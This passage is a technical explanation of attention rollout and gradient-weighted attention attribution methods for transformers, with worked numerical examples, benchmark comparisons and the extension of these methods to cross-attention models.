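Gildenblat's changes affect which weights enter the product, but the product still contains only attention weights. Suppose a one-layer model classifies a review that praises a "great" cast and criticizes a "dull" plot. CLS gives each word a weight of 0.5. At full weight, the value vector of "great" would raise the positive-review logit by 4, and that of "dull" would lower it by 3. At half weight, they contribute +2 and −1.5, for a total of 0.5, but rollout gives the two words equal scores.

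If the target were the logit for a negative review, "dull" would count as evidence in favour, but the rollout map would be the same. The model computes all its attention maps before the classifier turns the final CLS vector into logits, so reversing the sign of every weight in the classifier would reverse the ranking of the classes without changing the map. Accordingly, the rollout implementation in PyHealth, a medical software library, runs the model forwards once and discards any gradients of the attention maps. Gildenblat also notes in his README that a map of where attention went doesn't establish whether the network used those places for its classification.

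Rollout also cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Its scores are never negative, so those for "great" and "dull" can differ only in size. A reader who sees both words highlighted under the label "positive" may well conclude that both supported it. Producing a different map for each class would not necessarily fix this, because the maps could still omit the sign of each contribution.

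The product of attention maps also ignores the value vectors, so in the example "dull" would score as high as "great" even if its value vector were close to zero. The product also omits the normalisation steps, which rescale each vector, and the feed-forward networks, which can amplify a token's small contribution or erase a large one.

Rollout's fixed weight of one half for the residual connection can cause large errors for the same reason. If a model's attention output were only a tenth as large as the vector it is added to, each token would keep 10/11 of its own content per layer. After 12 layers, 32% of the token's content would never have moved, but rollout would give 0.5¹², or 0.02%.

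Finally, the average over heads gives every head the same influence. *GMAR* (2025), a proposal for weighting heads by gradients, criticises rollout for overlooking these differences and warns that the maps may mislead. A head whose output the next matrix multiplies by nearly zero has no effect on the prediction, but in a layer of 12 heads it still supplies a twelfth of the average. Averaging also pairs every head with every head in the next layer. With two heads per layer, for instance, the product of the averages is

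½(W₂ᵃ + W₂ᵇ) · ½(W₁ᵃ + W₁ᵇ) = ¼(W₂ᵃW₁ᵃ + W₂ᵃW₁ᵇ + W₂ᵇW₁ᵃ + W₂ᵇW₁ᵇ)

Here a and b label the heads, and the identity matrix is left out. Each of the four routes counts equally, even if head a of layer 2 does not use the output of head b of layer 1. ViT-Base, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 12¹² such routes, about 8.9 trillion.

Rollout can still be useful despite these omissions. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, point out that although the model never averages its heads or multiplies its attention maps, rollout does use the matrices that route information. They tested it on images of semiconductor wafers, which the models sorted into eight defect patterns and a defect-free class. They deleted the regions ranked highest by each explanation first and measured the average remaining score, where lower is better. A small Vision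 Transformer explained with rollout scored 0.211. Three other networks, explained with the gradient-based method Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525.

However, the comparison is between different models as well as different methods, and it depends on how the regions are deleted. The scores come from replacing the regions with zeros. When they were blurred instead, the order of the models reversed. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the model's confidence, scored about 0.1 on all four models, better than rollout. On these wafers, rollout may well find some of what the model used, but RISE found more without using attention.

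### Why the rows converge

Even if attention weights described each layer perfectly, repeated multiplication would blur the result. This is easiest to derive for uniform attention, where every token gives the same weight 1/n to each of the n tokens. The attention map is then J/n, where J is the matrix of all ones, and one layer of rollout is

A = 0.5I + 0.5J/n

Averaging something that is already an average changes nothing, so J/n times J/n is again J/n. Two layers give 0.25I + 0.75J/n, and L layers give

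Aᴸ = 0.5ᴸ I + (1 − 0.5ᴸ) J/n

Expanding the product into 2ᴸ equally weighted maps gives the same result. One map uses no attention and is the identity matrix, and the others each equal J/n.

With 12 layers, 0.5ᴸ is 0.00024. For an image with 197 tokens, the CLS row has 0.532% in the column for CLS itself and 0.507% in the column for each patch. Each patch's row has the same values, except that the slightly larger one is in that patch's own column. The CLS row therefore contains almost nothing specific to CLS.

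Equal scores for all patches are correct in this example, since every token attended equally to every other. But multiplication loses the differences between rows, and rows can converge without becoming flat. Suppose every token in every layer gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the same three tokens. By the same algebra, every row is almost exactly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) after 12 layers, so the map has the same clear peak for every position. A heatmap of the CLS row then shows which tokens the network attends to in general, but a viewer could easily mistake it for what CLS in particular gathered.

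This may explain why Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout patterns became more distinct in the upper layers of their verb-number model, even though raw attention was almost uniform above layer 3. Multiplying a rollout matrix by J/n replaces each row with the average of all rows. Nearly uniform upper layers would therefore preserve any extra weight the lower layers gave to certain tokens and spread it to every position.

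Gildenblat's method slows this convergence by discarding the lowest attention weights. If a row keeps only 0.4 of its attention, the identity supplies 71% of the rescaled row, as with the minimum over heads, so each layer mixes the positions less. This may be partly why his maps look sharper, although he didn't test it.

### The first token in decoders

Language models that generate text use causal masking, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and its row in every layer's attention map is a 1 followed by zeros. Any weight that reaches the first position stays there in all further multiplications.

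If the second token divides its attention equally between the first token and itself in every layer, then mixing in the identity gives it a weight of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the first token. After L layers its weight on itself is 0.75ᴸ, which is 3% for 12 layers and 0.01% for 32. In a 32-layer model, rollout therefore attributes almost all of the second token's final vector to the first token, although the second token never attended more to the first token than to itself.

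Later tokens take only slightly longer to lose their weight. If token k spreads its attention evenly over the first k positions, that attention is on average (k − 1)/2 positions from position 1. The half of the weight carried by the residual connection stays at the full distance of k − 1, so each layer multiplies the average distance by 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. For the hundredth token in a 32-layer model, the average distance falls from 99 positions to about 0.01. Since every other position is at least 1 away from the first, at most 1% of the weight can lie outside the first position.

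This bias would appear with any text. Many trained decoders also give the first token unusually high attention, and rollout compounds the two effects. To correct the bias, Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising the weights by the receptive field, the set of tokens that each position can attend to. They didn't give or test a formula.

### Contraction in trained models

Trained attention is not uniform, so these calculations don't show how quickly the rows converge in practice. To study this, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, used the theory of Markov chains, which also involves products of matrices whose rows sum to 1. They measured convergence with the Dobrushin coefficient, κ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of a matrix's two most different rows. It is 0 when all the rows are identical and 1 when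 two rows have no nonzero entries in the same column.

In the two-layer example used earlier to introduce rollout, the raw attention weights of layer 1 have κ = 0.5. Mixing in the identity raises this to 0.75, because each token keeps more of its own content. In general, Biccari and colleagues show that a layer with attention map W has

κ(½(I + W)) ≤ ½(1 + κ(W))

and that the value on the left can't fall below (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)). For 197 tokens that minimum is 0.497. A single layer can therefore reduce the differences between rows by little more than half, however uniform its attention is.

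The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. If every attention map has κ of at most 0.5, the rollout matrix after 12 layers has a coefficient of at most 0.75¹², or about 0.03. If κ is only known to be below 0.9, the bound is 0.54, so the rows can still differ considerably. Softmax weights are positive, so κ is below 1 in every layer. But it could approach 1 in deeper layers, and Biccari and colleagues stress that convergence with depth is not guaranteed.

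Their main theorem shows that when κ is small, every row of the rollout matrix is close to one common profile, the average of all the rows, and the total difference between any row and this profile is less than 2κ. The theorem doesn't determine the shape of the profile, which may be flat or sharply peaked.

They measured κ in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. The models had between 3 and 20 layers, and the results average three training runs. Uniform attention would give exactly 0.5ᴸ:

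| Layers | κ with uniform attention | κ measured after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.00049 | 0.00076 |
| 15 | 0.000031 | 0.000054 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000015 |

The trained models stay within a factor of two of the uniform case at every depth shown, so the simple calculation is a good approximation, at least for these models. However, Biccari and colleagues averaged the rollout matrices of all test subjects before measuring κ. Averaging can hide differences between rows when those differences point in different directions for different people, so a single person's matrix may have converged less.

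The common profile did not become flat. The absolute differences between the profile and equal shares, summed over all variables, were 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models and 0.018 in untrained ones. Training clearly changes the profile, but the departures from equal shares are mild. With 72 variables, an equal share is 1.39%, and a total difference of 0.15 means that variables depart from that share by about 15% on average, for example to 1.6% or 1.2%.

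Rankings based on such small differences deserve some caution. Biccari and colleagues compared the rankings with scores from a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values. The two methods shared between two and five of their top six variables, but the correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. The researchers conclude that rollout describes how attention spreads through the network, and they don't claim that it explains the predictions.

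These are small models of tabular data, and image or language models may behave differently. A head that attends mostly to its own patch and its neighbours keeps the rows for distant patches different, so the rows would converge more slowly in a Vision Transformer with many such heads. Unlike models with a CLS token, these models average the final vectors, so they treat all variables equally at the output.

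Convergence of the rollout matrix also differs from rank collapse, in which the model's token vectors become alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that rank collapse happens extremely quickly in networks made of attention alone. Ordinary transformers also have residual connections and feed-forward networks, which counteract the collapse. Rollout gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half and leaves out the feed-forward networks. If two token vectors have become similar, a feed-forward network can enlarge the remaining difference. No later layer can do this in rollout, because multiplying by another of its matrices never increases κ. The rows of a rollout matrix can therefore be almost identical while the model's token vectors are still clearly different.

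## Weighting attention by its gradient, 2020–2021

Rollout gives every head the same influence and produces the same map for every class. Abnar and Zuidema had suggested adjusting the attention weights with gradients, and two projects from December 2020 did so. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) combined gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Gildenblat's repository for image models has an option that multiplies the attention weights by their gradients. A few months later, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) dropped LRP and also multiplied the attention weights by their gradients.

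### What the product estimates

Let y be the target score and a a single attention weight. A straight-line approximation gives

y(a) − y(0) ≈ a · ∂y/∂a

The right-hand side, attention times gradient, estimates how far the score would fall if that one weight were zero and the layer's other weights stayed the same.

In the earlier example of a film review, the gradients of the positive-review logit are 4 for "great" and −3 for "dull". Both attention weights are 0.5, so the products of gradient and weight are 2 and −1.5. These are exactly the words' contributions to the logit, because the logit in that one-layer model is a linear function of the weights. For a negative-review logit with the opposite sign, the products are −2 and 1.5. The map now depends on the class, and its signs distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

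The gradient also accounts for parts of the network that rollout leaves out. The backward pass runs from the target score through the later layers, the feed-forward networks, the normalisation steps and the value vectors. Tokens with negligible value vectors therefore get products close to zero, and each head's contribution depends on its effect on the score.

In deeper models the estimate is approximate, and it can be badly wrong where the score has levelled off. Suppose the score is 2a but can't exceed 1. At a = 0.8 the gradient is zero, so the product is too, although removing the weight would lower the score from 1 to 0. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, 2025) uses a similar expansion to motivate a later gradient-based method, but for a small change in the attention map, not for setting a large weight to zero.

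The sign of the product doesn't reliably show whether a word counts for or against a class, because it can differ between two models that always give the same output. This is possible because the weights in a row always add up to 1. Suppose the values in the review example were 8 for "great" and 1 for "dull", and the classifier subtracted a constant 4 from the logit. The total would still be 4 + 0.5 − 4 = 0.5, and this model would give the same output as the original for any attention weights that add up to 1. But the product for "dull" would be +0.5 instead of −1.5. Setting the weight for "dull" to zero lowers the score here only because the weight for "great" stays the same, whereas the softmax would give the missing weight to other tokens.

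### Three versions and their names

The 2021 version is the simplest to write down. For each layer, Chefer and colleagues compute a weighted map

M = meanₕ((∇A ⊙ A)⁺)

Here A is one head's attention map and ∇A holds the gradient of the target score for each of its weights. The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, ⁺ replaces negative products with zero, and meanₕ averages over heads. They start with the identity matrix, C = I, and update it at every layer, beginning with the one closest to the input:

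C ← C + MC

Since C + MC = (I + M)C, this is the same product over layers as in rollout, with M in place of the averaged attention map. The identity again stands for the residual connection. The method needs one forward pass to record the attention maps and one backward pass to record their gradients.

The December 2020 version has the same form but multiplies the gradient by the relevance of each attention weight instead of the weight itself. Chefer and colleagues give the class being explained a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0, and pass this back through the network with LRP. In linear layers, they count only contributions that are not negative. Two operations need extra care:

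- **Attention multiplies two matrices**, the attention map and the values. The standard rule gives each of them the full relevance, so the total doubles.
- **Residual connections add two vectors.** The total stays the same, but the parts can become enormous. If 1,000 and −999 add up to 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,000 and −999.

In both cases, Chefer and colleagues rescale the two parts in proportion to their absolute size so that they add up to the original relevance. The parts in the residual example become 0.5003 and 0.4997. This keeps the values from growing too large, but the input that lowered the sum now has almost as much positive relevance as the one that raised it.

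The 2020 paper writes its product as Ā⁽¹⁾ · Ā⁽²⁾ · … · Ā⁽ᴮ⁾, where each Ā is the identity plus the weighted map of one block (a transformer layer). The paper numbers blocks from the output, so block 1 is the last layer and goes on the left, as in rollout. Anyone who implements the formula with the usual numbering, which starts at the input, will multiply the layers in reverse order.

In *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, Gildenblat describes his option as an attempt to improve on rollout with class-specific maps. A forum user posted what appears to be a version of his code in *Suggestions of memory efficiency*. This version multiplies attention by its gradient, averages over heads and only then sets negative values to zero. It then discards the smallest entries, as Gildenblat's plain rollout does. Orobix's *vit explainability*, part of a software library, has a similar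 class with a default discard ratio of 0.9.

The order of averaging and zeroing matters when heads give a token values of opposite sign. If one head gives +0.5 and another −0.6, averaging first yields −0.05, which becomes 0, while zeroing first yields (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Chefer and colleagues zero first, so a token gets credit if any head has a positive value for the class, even if the other heads' negative values are larger. This is one source of the background noise found in later tests.

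Later authors used a confusing variety of names for these methods. The 2021 paper calls its predecessor Transformer Attribution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, shorten the two names to TransAtt and GenAtt, while Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, use T-Attr and GAE. Achtibat and colleagues use Grad×AttnRoll for what appears to be the 2021 version. Sula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers*, uses the name TransMM for a method that combines attention with class-specific gradients, and ranks it among the strongest for vision transformers.

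| | Gildenblat | Chefer and colleagues, December 2020 | Chefer and colleagues, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplies | Attention weight | LRP relevance of the attention weight | Attention weight |
| Negative products become zero | After averaging heads | Before averaging heads | Before averaging heads |
| Smallest entries | Discards a chosen share | Keeps all | Keeps all |
| Names in use | Gradient Attention Rollout | Transformer Attribution, T-Attr, TransAtt | GAE, GenAtt, Grad×AttnRoll, TransMM |

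"Gradient Rollout" is the least precise of the names. Barkan and colleagues present it as their own variant, which replaces each attention map with attention times gradient, and they leave the exact implementation to their code. Barekatain and Glocker's *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses Gildenblat's longer form. Comparing published "gradient rollout" scores therefore requires checking which formula produced each one.

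### A worked example

The two-layer example used to introduce rollout had a CLS row of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) in layer 2. Suppose that row is the average of two heads, with the following gradients:

| Layer 2, CLS row | CLS | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Head 1, gradient | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Head 1, product | 0 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Head 2, gradient | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
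| Head 2, product | 0 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| Average with negatives set to zero | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

Both heads attend most to b, and b lowers the target score in both. Adding the identity matrix turns the last row into (1, 0.35, 0).

For layer 1, suppose the same procedure gives these weighted rows:

| Layer 1, weighted map M | CLS | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
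| b | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

With the identity added, the rows become (1, 0.2, 0.05), (0, 1.1, 0) and (0, 0.05, 1.1). The CLS row of the product gives the scores:

- a: 1 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 1.1 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.585
- b: 1 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0 + 0 × 1.1 = 0.05

Plain rollout gives a and b almost the same share, 0.315 and 0.305. Gradient weighting makes their scores differ by a factor of nearly 12, which is an improvement for anyone who wants to know what supported the prediction. CLS scores 1, but Chefer and colleagues leave special tokens out of the final map.

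The score of b is misleading, though, because b counted against the class in both heads of layer 2, with an average product of −0.425. If that value had been kept and layer 1 were unchanged, b would have scored 0.05 − 0.425 × 1.1, or about −0.42. After zeroing, only its small contribution in layer 1 remains. A heatmap would show b as weak support for the class when it was substantial evidence against it. A token that hardly affected the model could receive the same 0.05.

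### Rescaling the target score

Expanding the product shows another difference from rollout:

(I + M₂)(I + M₁) = I + M₁ + M₂ + M₂M₁

Each entry of M₁ and M₂ contains one gradient, so it has the units of the target score, while M₂M₁ contains two gradients and has the units of the score squared. The formula adds these terms despite their different units. The product M₂M₁ also counts layer 2's effect twice, because a gradient in layer 1 already includes everything layer 2 does with layer 1's output, and multiplying by M₂ includes it again.

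As a result, the map depends on the scale of the score. In the worked example, a receives 0.2 through layer 1 alone, 0.35 through layer 2 alone and 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 through both. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves the order of the classes unchanged but also multiplies every gradient by 10. The three contributions become 2, 3.5 and 3.5, and the share that runs through both layers rises from 6% to 39%.

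Rescaling can change which token ranks first. Suppose token p scores 0.2 through a single attention step and token q scores 0.04 through two steps. If each step is multiplied by 10, p's score rises to 2 and q's rises to 4, because q's score is multiplied twice.

The effect grows with depth. In a 12-layer model where every row of M adds up to m, paths with one attention step have a total weight of 12m, and paths with two steps have 66m². At m = 0.01, the two-step paths have 5.5% as much weight as the one-step paths, but at m = 0.5 they have almost three times as much. So when gradients are small, the product is close to a sum of the layers' maps. That may be why Barkan and colleagues found that adding the matrices in their Gradient Rollout worked about as well as multiplying them.

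The choice between a logit and a probability has the same effect. For a binary classifier with a single logit, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, so at p = 0.99 every gradient is about a hundred times smaller. The 2020 paper defines the model's output as a vector of probabilities, and an implementation that uses logits instead gives more weight to long paths. The LRP version is also affected, because its relevances always start from 1 but its gradients grow with the score.

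### Tests on ImageNet

Chefer and colleagues tested the December 2020 version on ViT-Base, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked from 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting with the highest-scored in the positive test and the lowest-scored in the negative test, and measured the model's average classification accuracy as the masked share grew.

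They also compared the maps with hand-marked object outlines for 4,276 images, using mean intersection over union (mIoU). All figures are percentages, for maps that explain the predicted class:

| Method | Positive test (lower is better) | Negative test (higher is better) | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
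| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP through the whole network | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| LRP relevance, last attention layer | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Gradient × LRP relevance | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The paper's method came first in every column. The paper describes the lead in the masking tests as large, but its lead over rollout is 3 points in the positive test and only 1 point in the negative test. With 50,000 images, chance variation in each average is about 0.2 points, so the differences are probably real.

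The gap on the segmentation test is wider, at 6.5 points, but this test measures plausibility, and the size of the gap depends on the cut-off used to separate highlighted pixels from the rest. Average precision, which needs no cut-off, was 86.03 for the new method and 84.76 for rollout.

Chefer and colleagues tested whether the maps were class-specific by repeating the masking tests with maps for each image's correct class instead of the predicted one. Their method improved to 16.04 in the positive test and 55.04 in the negative test. LRP's scores hardly changed, which fits the researchers' observation that LRP's maps look nearly the same for every class. On photographs containing objects from two classes, only their method and Grad-CAM produced clearly different maps for each class, and the researchers found Grad-CAM's unconvincing.

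### Which parts of the method matter

The ablations, in which Chefer and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time, indicate where the improvement came from:

| Version | Positive test | Negative test | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention weight in place of the gradient | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
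| One layer near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

Replacing the gradient worsens the result by a little over 1 point in each masking test. The version that uses only the last layer involves no multiplication across layers, yet it beats rollout in the positive test and in segmentation, and does worse only in the negative test, by less than 1 point. Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining gradients with relevance. On this model, then, tracing information through all 12 layers helps, but less than choosing better weights for a single layer does.

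None of these experiments tests gradient times attention alone. Every version includes the LRP relevance, even the ablation without the gradient, which multiplies attention by relevance. The results therefore can't be credited to the simpler formula, although readers could easily make that mistake because the two methods have the same authors and nearly the same equation.

In their 2021 paper, Chefer and colleagues filled part of this gap by repeating the masking tests on ViT-Base without LRP. For the predicted class, gradient times attention scored 17.32 in the positive test and 54.61 in the negative test. The LRP version was 0.29 points better in the positive test and 0.45 worse in the negative test. With maps for the correct class, gradient times attention scored 16.72 and 55.67.

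These differences are too small to justify LRP's extra work. LRP needs a custom implementation of every layer, whereas the simpler method only records attention maps and gradients. Chefer and colleagues recommend leaving LRP out. They did not repeat the segmentation comparison on ViT-Base, so the figure of 61.95 applies only to the LRP version. Most of the 2021 paper concerns models with cross-attention, in which one set of tokens attends to another and the update needs further rules.

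### The Movie Reviews test

For text, Chefer and colleagues used film reviews in which annotators had marked the passages that supported a positive or negative verdict. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,600 reviews and explained its predictions on 200 others. For each method, they highlighted the 10 highest-scored tokens, then 20, and so on up to 80. They compared the highlighted tokens with the marked passages using token F1, which combines the share of highlighted tokens that annotators had marked and the share of marked tokens that were highlighted.

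The December 2020 version scored higher than all the baselines, however many tokens were highlighted. Every method scored higher with more tokens, partly because highlighting only a few limits the possible score. If the annotators marked 100 tokens and a method highlights 10, all correctly, it finds only a tenth of the marked text and scores about 0.18.

The maps are more informative than the ranking. Rollout mostly highlighted the SEP token. The new method found different words supporting each class, while Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted evidence for the opposite class. BERT's tokenizer split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the new method assigned the two pieces to opposite classes.

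This benchmark has a clear flaw as a test of faithfulness, as Chefer and colleagues point out. Annotators marked whole sentences, so a method that highlights both positive and negative words in a sentence can match the annotations better than one that selects only the words supporting the verdict. Chefer and colleagues suspect that this helped LRP relevance from the last layer. Their own method scored highest despite being at a disadvantage.

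The original experiments left out the question-answering tasks in the same benchmark because the inputs exceeded BERT's limit of 512 tokens. The experiments therefore did not test how the method behaves when a model has to find a short answer in a passage.

### Missing negative evidence and squared relevance

Achtibat and colleagues object that the 2021 version can assign only positive attributions and ignores evidence against the class. Once the negative products are removed, no later step can restore them, because the matrices being multiplied have only nonnegative entries. In a binary task, explaining the opposing class instead may recover much of the missing evidence. With 1,000 classes, it is less clear which other class to explain.

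Their criticism of the December 2020 version is more technical. They argue that gradient times LRP relevance approximates a mean of squared relevances and not the relevance itself. If the LRP relevance of an attention weight is close to attention times gradient, R ≈ Ag, then multiplying by the gradient again gives

gR ≈ Ag² = R²/A

If two attention weights are both 0.5 and their gradients are 1 and 2, their estimated contributions are 0.5 and 1, a ratio of 1 to 2. The method instead scores them 0.5 and 2, a ratio of 1 to 4. It exaggerates large contributions, so its scores can't be read as shares of the output.

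The product can also lose the gradient's sign. A gradient of −2 would give R = −1 and a product of +2, so strong evidence against the class would look the same as strong evidence for it, and the zeroing step wouldn't remove it. In practice this can't happen everywhere, since the method produces different maps for different classes. Chefer and colleagues' LRP rules favour positive relevance, and where R is positive the product keeps the gradient's sign. The simpler version avoids the problem because attention weights are never negative.

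Achtibat and colleagues also criticise the appearance of rollout-based maps, which have the low resolution of the patch grid and often show checkerboard patterns.

### The faithfulness violation test

Most removal tests check whether the highlighted tokens matter, but not in which direction. Liu and colleagues designed the faithfulness violation test to check direction. It takes the token x* with the largest score w in absolute value, removes it and measures the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

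ΔC = confidence with x* − confidence without x*

The test counts a violation when w and ΔC have opposite signs. Suppose removing the word with the highest positive score in a map raises the confidence from 0.80 to 0.85. Then ΔC is −0.05, which means the word scored as the main support for the prediction actually lowered the confidence in it.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, including ones for sentiment classification and questions about images. They averaged the results of three ways of removing tokens: deleting them, blocking attention to them, and replacing them with a placeholder. Raw attention did badly, with violations in about 40% of cases on two models that answer questions about images. GenAtt, the 2021 version, generally did best on the transformers they tested. They found that the usual removal scores hardly differed between maps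 with and without violations, so they wouldn't have revealed the problem.

They then separated the size of the gradient from its sign. The table gives the share of cases with a violation:

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | VQA 2.0 (image questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
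| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that an explanation must be able to identify direction. The full gradient clearly does best, but its size alone reduces violations at least as much as its sign alone, and considerably more on AG News. A score based on size can't be negative, so it can't identify direction. It probably succeeds because it selects more influential tokens, and the most influential token usually supports the prediction. Part of the gradient's advantage therefore comes from better selection rather than its sign.

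That also limits what the good result for GenAtt can prove. The test checks only the highest-scored token, so a method that deletes all negative evidence passes if that token supports the prediction. In the worked example, token a would pass, and the test would never check the misleading 0.05 for token b. The test also does not account for the size of ΔC, so a drop of 0.001 counts as much as a drop of 0.5.

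The Yelp and AG News figures come from recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention mechanism, which are simpler than transformers. Attention times gradient had a violation rate 14 percentage points higher on the transformers in the study. In a separate experiment on Yelp and SST, the rate rose for almost every method as Liu and colleagues added layers. A straight-line estimate would be expected to get worse with added layers, because the score is a less linear function of each attention weight when more nonlinear layers follow it.

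## Extending the method to cross-attention, 2021

The formula for gradient-weighted rollout applies to a single set of tokens that attends to itself, but many transformers have two. A model that answers questions about photographs has text tokens and image tokens, and a translation model has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation token by token. Karim and Wildes (2023), in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, describe self-attention as capturing relationships within one token set and cross-attention as capturing those between two. In cross-attention, one set supplies the queries and the other the keys and values. Chefer and colleagues extended the method to models with cross-attention in their March 2021 paper.

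### Why a single product fails

Suppose a question has 3 tokens and a photograph has 36 regions. When the question attends to the photograph, the attention map has 3 rows and 36 columns. Rollout's first step, adding the identity matrix, fails because that matrix represents each question token's own content and the map has no columns for question tokens. Its second step, multiplying the result by the maps of other layers, fails because two 3 by 36 matrices can't be multiplied.

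Displaying the cross-attention map alone avoids the multiplication, but in an encoder-decoder model the map's columns represent positions in the encoder's output, where self-attention has already mixed the input tokens. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared these maps with scores they obtained by masking parts of the audio and measuring the change in the output. They estimated that cross-attention captured only about half of the input's relevance. When they masked the encoder's output instead, which excludes the encoder's mixing from the comparison, the best figures were between 52% and 75%. The encoder's mixing probably explains part, but not all, of the gap.

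One solution is to put both sets of tokens into one square matrix. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a row and a column for every token, which would be 39 of each here. It places the cross-attention map in the block with question rows and image columns. Chefer and colleagues instead keep the four blocks as separate matrices and give each its own update rule.

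### The update rules

Let t stand for text and i for image. The matrix Rᵗⁱ has a row for each text token and a column for each image region, and its entries estimate how much each region has contributed to each text token so far. Rᵗᵗ, Rⁱⁱ and Rⁱᵗ work the same way. Before the first layer, each token contains only itself and neither set has received anything from the other, so

Rᵗᵗ = I, Rⁱⁱ = I, Rᵗⁱ = 0, Rⁱᵗ = 0

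For each attention layer, M is again the gradient-weighted map. When the text attends to itself, the updates are

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + M Rᵗᵗ
Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + M Rᵗⁱ

The update to Rᵗᵗ is the same as in ordinary self-attention. Rᵗⁱ needs an update too, because a text token that attends to another text token also takes in any image information that token already contains.

When the text attends to the image, the updates are

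Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ M R̄ⁱⁱ
Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + M Rⁱᵗ

The update to Rᵗᵗ accounts for text content that returns to the text after passing through the image tokens. In the update to Rᵗⁱ, the factor R̄ⁱⁱ converts attention to image positions into attention to the original image regions. The same rules apply with t and i exchanged when the image attends to itself or to the text.

The bar marks a normalised matrix. To normalise Rⁱⁱ, Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity, which leaves only what self-attention has added, then divide each row of the remainder by its sum and add the identity back. They explain that the remainder is typically small because its values have been multiplied by gradients. If a row of the remainder adds up to 0.04, the token's own content, with a weight of 1, outweighs everything it drew from other positions by 25 to 1. After normalisation, both parts have a weight of 1.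 Plain rollout doesn't need this step because its attention rows already add up to 1.

### A small encoder-decoder model

An encoder-decoder model needs fewer rules because the encoder never attends to the decoder. There is no Rᵉᵈ (e for encoder, d for decoder), and the rule that sends content back through the other set is not needed.

Consider an encoder with two tokens, a and b, and a decoder with one token. Each has a single layer. Suppose the weighted maps are:

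| Attention | Weighted map M |
|---|---|
| Encoder, token a drawing on (a, b) | 0.03, 0.01 |
| Encoder, token b drawing on (a, b) | 0.03, 0.01 |
| Decoder token drawing on itself | 0.1 |
| Decoder token drawing on (a, b) | 0.02, 0.03 |

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Encoder self-attention changes Rᵉᵉ from the identity to the rows (1.03, 0.01) and (0.03, 1.01).
2. Decoder self-attention changes Rᵈᵈ from 1 to 1.1. Rᵈᵉ stays at (0, 0), since the decoder hasn't yet received anything from the encoder.
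3. Normalisation turns each remainder row (0.03, 0.01) into (0.75, 0.25). With the identity added back, the rows of R̄ᵉᵉ are (1.75, 0.25) and (0.75, 1.25). The decoder's remainder of 0.1 becomes 1, so R̄ᵈᵈ is 2.
4. Cross-attention adds 2 × (0.02, 0.03) × R̄ᵉᵉ to Rᵈᵉ. Token a receives 2 × (0.02 × 1.75 + 0.03 × 0.75) = 0.115, and token b receives 2 × (0.02 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 1.25) = 0.085.

The explanation is the decoder token's row of Rᵈᵉ, (0.115, 0.085), which ranks a first. The weighted cross-attention map alone ranks b first, but position b had taken in content from a. The ranking depends on the normalisation, because without it the row would be about (0.024, 0.034) and b would still rank first.

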